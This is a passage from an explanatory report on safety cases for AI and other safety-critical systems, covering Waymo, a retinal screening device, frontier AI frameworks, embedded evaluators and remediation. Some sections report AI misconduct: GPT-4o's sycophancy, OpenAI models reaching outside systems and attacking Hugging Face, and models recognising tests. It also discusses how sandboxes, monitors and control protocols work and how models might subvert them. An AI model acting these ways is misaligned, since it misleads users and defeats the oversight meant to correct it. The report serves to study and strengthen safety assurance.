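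This defence is reasonable, but it relies on hindsight and on an ideal version of the practice. Many of the same weaknesses had come up in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses criticised companies for using outside consultants to write their safety cases, and criticised auditors for checking paperwork but not what staff did. If organisations repeatedly produce bad cases, regulators have to consider how companies are likely to use the method as well as how they should use it.

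Other defenders reply that the bias isn't specific to safety cases. Ladkin (2014) argues in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that if the bias were such a serious problem, the people who assess civil aircraft should suffer from it badly too. A message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same list, describes companies that present the same material for the same equipment under safety-case and rule-based systems, and assessors who work the same way under both. These observations are informal, and people are poor judges of their own bias, but they do suggest that replacing safety cases with a list of rules wouldn't remove the bias.

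Habli and colleagues take the risk of confirmation bias seriously but reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that developers write safety cases only after finishing the system. The early work at York and Adelard required developers to develop the safety case and the system together. Assurance 2.0 answers Leveson more directly, since writing a counter-case means trying to show that the system is unsafe. This will help only if the critics are independent enough to raise objections that the developers would not welcome.

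### Bad arguments in real cases

Even honest writers can produce arguments that don't support their conclusions. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. Two reviewers read each case separately and then agreed on a final list of fallacies.

| Safety case | Fallacies on the final list | Fallacies that both reviewers had found |
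|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical distances between aircraft over Europe | 29 | 4 |
| A store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 |
| Air traffic control for all European airspace | 14 | 4 |

The case for smaller distances contained four reasons for believing that the design of the flight-crew training was valid, but only one was relevant. The other three showed that someone had specified parts of the training, not that the design was valid.

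The case for all European airspace contained what Greenwell and colleagues call fallacious composition, the same mistake as concluding that a hospital assistant is safe because its components are certified. One of its arguments covered each geographic area separately, and nobody had considered what could go wrong when a controller in one area hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

Both airspace cases were preliminary, so their writers might have corrected some of these faults later. Greenwell and colleagues chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow, and three cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are. The researchers assessed only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe, and a safe system can have a badly argued case.

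A defender could also count the study in favour of safety cases. The reviewers were not experts in air traffic control or radioactive waste, yet they could find gaps because the writers had set out their reasoning. With a checklist, the same poor reasoning might never have been written down. Buhl and colleagues see it as a main benefit of safety cases that an explicit argument makes it easier for outsiders to notice what a developer has missed.

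The low agreement between the reviewers weakens this defence. In the first case, they differed partly because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring mistake. But each reviewer also found two ambiguous passages there, and they had none in common. The hospital would be unwise to depend on one person's review of its case.

### Calculating confidence in an argument

Some researchers have tried to make reviews less subjective by calculating confidence. Typically, assessors score each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods and, for nine of them, found examples that produced implausible results. For the other three, they had no worked example they could both reproduce and plausibly modify.

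One method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines evidence and treats uncertainty separately from evidence against a claim. Graydon and Holloway applied the method to a system with 21 hazards. They then replaced the good evidence about one hazard with very bad evidence. Finally, they combined 19 of the other hazards into one without changing the system.

| List of hazards | Evidence about one hazard | Calculated support for the claim that all hazards are under control |
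|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards | Good | 0.80 |
| 21 hazards | Very bad | 0.77 |
| The same hazards, with 19 combined into one | Very bad | 0.08 |

Strong evidence about the other hazards almost hid the bad evidence. With this method, the claim passed in the second row and failed in the third, although the rows differed only in how the engineers had divided up the list. In another method, reducing confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

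Graydon and Holloway found little experimental evidence that the methods work well most of the time. They argue that supporters would need such evidence to dismiss these cases as unusual. In one experiment, a formula's results differed from the judgements of 31 students by about as much as the students' judgements varied when they repeated them. But the researchers had used those students' judgements to adjust the formula, and they didn't explain in their papers how they had avoided testing it on the same data.

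Rushby's explanation is that the methods ignore the logic of the argument. If a claim requires every hazard to be under control, one uncontrolled hazard makes it false, however good the evidence about the others. This is the same problem as the weighted score that let a product with poor safety pass. The reply explains the results in the table and supports the Assurance 2.0 approach of checking the logic first and then assessing the evidence for each subclaim.

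An assurance case can still use probabilities. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby is more optimistic about them than the NASA report he builds on. The hospital could legitimately multiply 20 in a million by one in 20 if the pharmacist's miss rate were based on the right kind of mistake, because the formula would then follow from how the system works. A formula that averages scores for unrelated evidence has no such basis.

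### Do assurance cases reduce accidents?

Habli and colleagues support the use of safety cases but describe the evidence for their value as poor. The main study they found is *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), another report for NASA. They draw seven claims about benefits from it, including that assurance cases organise information better than conventional methods and allocate responsibility more clearly. But the report relies entirely on interviews and published literature, and the literature included very little systematic research. Other publications describe successful large projects that used safety cases, but Habli and colleagues consider these accounts little more than detailed anecdotes.

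Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly believe safety cases are effective. This belief is useful evidence about whether engineers find the work worthwhile, but it can't show that safety cases reduce deaths. If accidents fell after an industry adopted safety cases, it would also be hard to attribute the fall to them. Britain's offshore industry, for instance, adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster, but it also changed its equipment and its regulator.

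Defenders point out that most other safety activities lack such evidence too. Habli and colleagues therefore want to compare safety cases with the alternatives, such as detailed standards for each industry. They reject the assumption that a safety case might have no effect, because it always costs money that a company could have spent on something else. If engineers spend six months writing a case, its effect should be compared with that of six months of extra testing or hazard analysis.

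Accidents are too rare for a small study to show whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose writing a safety case reduces overdoses from one in a million orders to one in two million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 45 million orders with a case and the same number without. If each hospital handles 500 orders a day, that means about 250 hospitals in each group for a year. A large national health service might manage this, but there aren't enough nuclear power stations in the world for a similar study.

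Researchers could learn more quickly by studying how a safety case is supposed to prevent accidents. They could plant faults in designs, ask some teams to write assurance cases and others to spend the same time on hazard analysis, and count how many faults each group finds. Habli and colleagues recommend testing rival explanations of how safety cases work, including unfavourable ones. They also suggest observing engineers at work first, because the main benefit may come from having to understand the system well enough to explain it. If so, software that writes the case could remove that benefit even if it produced a better document.

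## Assurance cases for AI systems in use

The hospital's case about overdoses includes no claims about the language model, because the dose checker can enforce a maximum dose. But the hospital also needs drafts that name a suitable drug, and no simple program can check whether a drug is suitable. A claim that the drafts name suitable drugs has to rest partly on evidence about the model.

### What a learned model changes

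Traditional safety cases depend on a precise specification, known ways of failing and a design that stays the same until the next certification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems undermine nearly all of these assumptions. Developers train a language model to predict text without fully specifying correct behaviour, and find out afterwards what it can do.

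A model's abilities also depend on its instructions and tools. Suppose the supplier lets the hospital's model edit patient records so it can remove duplicate allergy entries. The model is the same, but it can now change the weight that the dose checker uses. The hospital's audit of 150,000 past orders found no dangerously wrong weights, but only people were entering weights then, so the audit no longer supports the hospital's figure.

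Often there is no agreed right answer either. For example, two doctors may choose different painkillers for the same patient. Developers then tend to argue that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. But Lee and colleagues point out that the older system may never have been certified. If 20 in every million of doctors' handwritten orders were dangerous, an assistant that was "no worse" could produce 20 times as many dangerous orders as the hospital allows.

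Updates are also a problem, because the hospital doesn't control the model. Suppose the supplier replaces it every six weeks and the hospital needs four weeks to repeat its tests. If each new version goes live immediately, the hospital is using an untested model two thirds of the time. If its contract lets it keep the old version until the tests are complete, it always has a tested model, but every improvement, including security fixes, arrives four weeks late.

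### Templates for AI safety cases

Lee and colleagues propose that developers build cases from a common set of parts. They distinguish assertions about a system, claims that it stays within a constraint, and claims about its capabilities. For the hospital, one constraint is that no draft skips the dose check, and one capability claim is that the model can't edit weights. The arguments can be demonstrations, comparisons, causal explanations, estimates of risk or appeals to norms. The seven families of evidence include expert judgement, formal methods, field data and studies of a model's inner mechanisms.

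They then combine these parts into four patterns for problems that AI developers often face: comparisons where there is no right answer, models that keep changing, abilities that emerge only in testing, and decisions that depend on a threshold.

They envisage software that updates the case after each test or design change, a regulator or accredited assessor who checks it, and a registry that keeps the approved versions. They also want to link claims to live measurements. The hospital could link its claim about suitable drugs to the share of drafts that pharmacists reject, and reopen the case if that share doubles after an update. This would catch mistakes that pharmacists notice, but if a new model made mistakes that were harder to spot, the rejection rate could fall even though the drafts had become more dangerous.

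A shared vocabulary would make assurance cases easier to compare, though it wouldn't strengthen their evidence. Two teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim".

### Driverless vehicles

UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. A manufacturer that follows it must write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard lists topics for the case to address, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, but it doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance.

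UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If a case includes the claim that the vehicle always stops for a school bus with its lights flashing, the manufacturer counts the times it doesn't. A count that is too high shows that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published its method for building a safety case but not the complete case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues at the company, takes "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top claim. It divides hazards into those that come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. The third group includes hazards from remote staff and maintenance, which makes both part of the system being assessed. Favarò and colleagues treat the case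 as something to revise throughout the life of the service, so approval of one software release in one city doesn't automatically extend to the next release or city.

Waymo also has extensive evidence from use. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025, and compared their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction on its own safety page, based on 127 million miles up to September 2025.

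This is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious crashes than human drivers on those roads. Waymo publishes the crash data, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer liability claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, although human drivers' claims are only an approximate guide to who caused a crash. Deaths are harder to compare because, at the US average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two fatal accidents in 127 million miles.

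The crash record reflects the combined performance of cars, remote staff, maintenance crews and other road users, so it comes closer to evidence about the whole system than any test of the driving software does. However, the recorded miles are spread across many versions of the software. To conclude that next month's version will be as safe, Waymo needs an argument about how it develops and checks each release.

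A good average can also hide a specific fault. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Such a fault would not appear in injury statistics until a car hit a child, but the indicator in the school-bus example would detect it on the first day.

### A device that screens for eye disease

Regulators of medical AI usually judge a narrower claim. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 it became the first device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinal damage, and it specified which camera to use.

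Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the device on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild damage (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (88.3% to 92.7%). The targets, set before the trial, were 85% for detection and 82.5% for clearance. At the measured detection rate, the device would miss about 128 of every 1,000 patients with more than mild damage, though the true number could be from 88 to 182. If it were 182, the device would fall short of the detection target.

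The trial included part of the surrounding system, since ordinary clinic staff took the photographs. It did not track whether patients with damage went on to see a specialist and kept their sight. Beede and colleagues (2020) later showed why the setting matters when they observed a different product, Google's screening system for the same disease, in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to assess, often because the room wasn't dark enough. Some patients then had to travel to another clinic, even if a nurse could see no sign of disease in the photograph.

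The FDA publishes a summary of its reasons for authorising a device like this one, and the trial is public, but the manufacturer's full submission is not. Retraining the program or using another camera may require a new review. The FDA now lets manufacturers avoid some repeat reviews with a predetermined change control plan, which states the changes they expect to make and the tests each new version must pass. A change outside the plan needs its own review. The hospital could ask for similar terms from the supplier of its language model, although it would be hard to list in advance how a general-purpose model might change.

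In England, the health service standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to write a clinical safety case, and DCB0160 requires the organisation that installs it to write another. If the invented hospital were in England, the supplier's case would cover the assistant's software, and the hospital's would cover its own clinics, wards and pharmacists. The clinic that records weights in pounds would belong in the hospital's case, but the hospital would think of including it only if the supplier had stated that the assistant needs kilograms.

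### Early proposals for frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no single use that a regulator could examine in the same way. Researchers began to adapt safety cases to them in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguished four arguments a developer could make. The first three are that the model can't cause the harm (inability), that it couldn't get past the safeguards even if it tried (control), and that it would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness, in the narrower sense of the word). In the fourth, people rely on the judgment of other AI systems that they have reason to believe.

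Buhl and colleagues urged governments to encourage the production and sharing of assurance cases by companies, and to consider using these cases to judge compliance with future laws. At the time, companies had promised little outside scrutiny. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that three developers intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

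The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed to worked examples. Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for arguing that a model can't give significant help with cyberattacks. Korbak and colleagues (2025) outlined a control argument for an AI agent inside an AI company. The main evidence would come from tests in which some people deliberately make a model try to steal data and others see whether the safeguards stop it. Mylius later examined this outline with STPA.

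Inability arguments are the simplest, but they stop working as models improve. They also depend on testers getting the best possible performance out of a model, since better tools or instructions may reveal abilities that the tests missed.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases. OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

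卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes three technical parts that each case should cover.

- Alignment training is meant to prevent a model from learning bad behaviour. AI agents find and repair training tasks that a model could cheat on, and staff review the data.
- Containment keeps the model inside a restricted computing environment called a sandbox. Testers attack the sandbox continually, and the company keeps records that nobody can alter.
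- Monitoring looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the training run stops automatically.

Each safeguard compensates for possible failures of the others, as in any defence in depth. But a monitor for known kinds of misbehaviour may miss a new kind, and a sandbox doesn't help if the model learns bad habits that appear only after release. Models often identify a situation as a likely test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

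Under the guidelines, once a team has written its case, a member of another team looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the first team must reply. This is similar to the counter-case in Assurance 2.0. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the documents, and any one of them can stop the run. A new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, should trigger a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

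The veto is a real change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Under that framework, an internal group recommended safeguards for releasing powerful models, and the company's leadership could approve or reject its recommendations, with oversight by a committee of the board. If three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw and judge independently, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one will object. But they all read the same documents and work for the same company, so they may well overlook the same flaw.

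Written dissent is also of little use if employees are afraid to write it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is only their side of a dispute, but an assessor of OpenAI's cases would have good reason to ask how often a dissenting report has changed a decision.

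OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the account beyond training, covering research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release, with different main safeguards at each stage. During research, models train without an internet connection, and monitoring stops a job if a model reaches the internet anyway. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An outsider could test that claim, but whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model could do in that time.

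OpenAI makes a related but broader promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced in May (OpenAI, 2026) and which explains how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI undertakes to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions in which that justification may stop holding. It treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it has sometimes assumed that the model has. This reverses the burden of proof in an inability argument, as readers of a safety case would want.

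### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers use similar arguments under different names. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or safety measures. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. In the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to publishing risk reports regularly and having outsiders review some of them.

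In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind commits to reviewing a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. It also commits to this review for some large-scale internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Both companies therefore connect tests to a conclusion about risk, which a list of benchmark scores doesn't do. They also choose the level of risk they will accept, whereas an airliner's manufacturer has to meet a limit that the regulator sets.

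### How much of the system each case covers

The table asks the same questions of a driverless taxi service, the retinal screening device and OpenAI's training runs.

| | Waymo | Retinal screening | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No unreasonable risk | Accurate enough detection of retinal damage | Acceptable risk in continuing a training run |
| Conditions | Approved areas, without a driver | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis, one type of camera | A particular run with its sandbox and monitors |
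| Evidence | Design analysis, tests and crash data | A trial with 900 patients | Checks on training, attacks on the sandbox and monitoring records |
| Review | Waymo's own safety staff, with permits from regulators where the law requires them | The FDA | Senior staff with vetoes, a board committee and outside assessors for some parts |
| Publication | The method and crash data | The trial and the FDA's summary | The guidelines, with some assessors' reports to follow |
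| What would void it | New software or areas without a fresh review, or a failed indicator | Changes outside the authorisation or an agreed plan | A new problem that undermines the argument |

Of the three, Waymo's approach covers the most of its system, because one company controls the cars, the remote staff and the maintenance, and the crash record measures harm directly. The device's trial covers the path from the patient's eye to the screening result, but not what happens afterwards. OpenAI's guidelines cover the model and its surroundings, including the people who can stop a run, but they apply to OpenAI's own system and not to its customers' systems.

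*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context. That context could be a hospital ward, but hardly "everything that customers may ask". OpenAI's legal framework also concentrates on extreme harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes losses above $1 billion. A model could meet that standard and still draft a fatal dose for one child. The hospital therefore needs its own safety case, which can use the developer's as evidence about the model.

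Defining the system is also hard. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, warns that a boundary can be not only too narrow but also so wide that it includes risks the designer can't control. Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at York, argues that applying these methods to advanced AI raises unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals. These problems matter more to a developer whose model writes and runs its own programs than to the hospital, whose assistant only drafts orders.

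### Outside assessors inside the company

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a frontier model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that this is too late. The developer's staff may already have used the model for months, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose so early in development that a test of the final model could not have caught it.

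In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. OpenAI then published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

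Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that control it or its successors.

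1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company's staff were using it.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claims support one another. A clean record in the third claim is weak evidence if the fourth is false, because monitors may have missed the attempts.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that would work inside the company. OpenAI describes their assessments as complementing its safety cases, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

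| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for high scores | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
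| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The pilot's terms restrict what the public will learn. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read safety case documents and a model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, although outside scrutiny may matter most for those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can tell the public what OpenAI refused to show it.

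Critics say this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

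Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that Apollo's team would look at training, testing and use inside OpenAI. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". If that remains the scope, Apollo may be able to check part of the first claim for one model. The other three claims would still depend on OpenAI's word, and a favourable report on the first would not show that the model is safe.

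Even when assessors have full access, customers and other outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system in a published assessment is the one they are using, or that the published record of the tests is complete (Tang, 2026, *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*). Tang compares this with operating systems, where a hash, a short code computed from a file, can identify each component. The hospital would need something similar for its language model.

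### Audits required by law

Embedded assessments are voluntary, so a company can narrow or end them. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). In California, OpenAI supports one bill on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors.

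A legal duty makes it harder for a developer to refuse an audit, but the audit's value depends on what the auditors may see and who chooses them. Auditors of the railway companies involved in the Ladbroke Grove crash had access and still checked mostly paperwork. Frontier developers release several models a year, so an annual audit of one model could soon be out of date. Auditors could learn more by choosing a recent update and asking which claims it led the developer to reopen, what new evidence the developer collected and who had the power to stop the release.

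## Remediation of deployed AI systems

Remediation means containing, correcting and rechecking a fault found in a system already in use. It is harder than fixing a prototype because people still depend on the system, and the fault may already have harmed some of them. A repair also changes the system, so it can undermine the case for the system's safety as easily as a supplier's update can.

### The steps of remediation

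Suppose a nurse notices that the hospital's assistant has drafted a 990 mg dose of paracetamol for a nine-year-old, because a clinic recorded the child's weight in pounds. The hospital goes through seven steps.

1. Detect the fault. The nurse reports the draft, and a safety officer finds two similar reports about patients from the same clinic.
2. Contain it. Ward staff weigh every patient from that clinic, and doctors write these patients' orders by hand. The form that replaces the language model during a breakdown wouldn't help, because the dose checker would still use the recorded weight.
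3. Diagnose the cause. Technicians trace the dose back to a weight without a unit. They keep the logs and a copy of the old software so that they can reproduce the mistake.
4. Correct it. The record search now converts pounds to kilograms and returns "unknown" if a weight has no unit.
5. Recheck the system. Engineers confirm that the assistant drafts the right dose for this child. They also repeat earlier tests to look for regressions, which are things that worked before the change and fail after it.
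6. Restore service. The assistant handles a few of the clinic's patients under close supervision, then all of them.
7. Inform those affected. The hospital tells the clinic, the supplier, any regulator that needs to know and every patient who received a wrong dose.

Containment comes before diagnosis because finding the cause can take days. Informing people should also start early, since the wards need a warning at once. A late or partial account can do further damage, as it did when Cruise's early reports left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

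OpenAI describes a similar sequence for safety incidents in its Frontier Governance Framework. Staff detect and assess an incident, investigate its cause and extent, contain it, work on longer-term solutions and report it where the law requires. The published outline has no separate step for showing that a solution worked.

If a fault appears in one request in 1,000, the hospital will probably see no recurrence on the first day after a repair, even if the repair did nothing. It would need about six days without the fault to be reasonably confident that the repair had any effect. Replaying the requests that originally failed is much quicker, but it tests only the forms of the fault already seen.

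### Choosing a correction

Engineers can correct an AI system in several ways. The speeds below are rough and depend on how well the organisation has prepared.

| Correction | Speed | Reach | Risk of regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the system | Minutes, if a substitute is ready | Ends all its failures and all its benefits | Staff make mistakes with the substitute |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Removes what the update introduced | Old faults and security holes return |
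| Retrain the model | Days to months | Can improve behaviour in cases nobody listed | High, because unrelated behaviour may change |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | Covers only the outputs it recognises | It blocks some acceptable outputs |
| Change the model's instructions | Minutes to hours | Covers every request, if the model complies | The model applies them too widely |
| Narrow its permissions or operating conditions | Minutes to days | Rules out whole classes of action or situation | Low for the software, but users may find workarounds |

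The quickest corrections are often best for containing a fault, while a slower one removes its cause. Rolling back to an earlier version is attractive because people already know how that version behaves. But it works only if the fault is new, so it would not help the hospital if every version of the assistant had misread weights in pounds. The old version must also still be available, which a supplier of language models may not guarantee.

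### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI used two of these corrections in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

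The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had also tested the combined model, and its automated tests looked good. Users in a small trial liked the new version too, but user approval is a poor way to detect flattery. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

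The rollback removed the regression within five days of the first release, but OpenAI published no measurements comparing the two versions. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the older version was probably somewhat sycophantic too. The company planned further changes to training, added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and promised to block future releases over behavioural problems, even when other measurements looked good.

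### Waymo and the school buses

The Waymo cars that illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin also had a regression. Waymo described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while children could still be crossing.

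The release reached most cars in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall it announced in December was a formal notice of this completed repair. Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company said that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not do so (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

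The Austin school district counted five more violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place, according to a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet. Some of the cars involved may not have received the updates yet, but this can't explain later incidents. By late January the district had documented 23 violations, and its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall (Education Week (2026)).

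One of these incidents happened on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, the car stopped correctly, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt.

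This was a different cause of the same hazard. Waymo's correction was meant to address cars moving off because their software classified them as blocking the bus. A test could have shown that the correction worked perfectly without showing whether remote staff would identify a bus correctly.

In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's correction was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer records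 the violation. The number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus would be better evidence.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman asks how outsiders can believe a company that says it has fixed a fault when its first two attempts failed (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). He estimates that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', though he describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

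### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo contained two later faults much faster by narrowing the conditions in which its cars operated. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

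The second fault shows the danger of lifting a restriction too soon. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations identified and responded to closures. But on 18 May, seven cars drove between traffic cones into construction areas in the San Francisco Bay Area.

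This time Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had addressed the underlying causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The filing, dated 2 July, came too soon to show whether the correction worked.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused work on its own models in August and September 2026 after models reached systems outside their test environments. The first incident, the attack on Hugging Face, occurred during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. OpenAI then examined the jobs one by one and let each resume only when it seemed safe.

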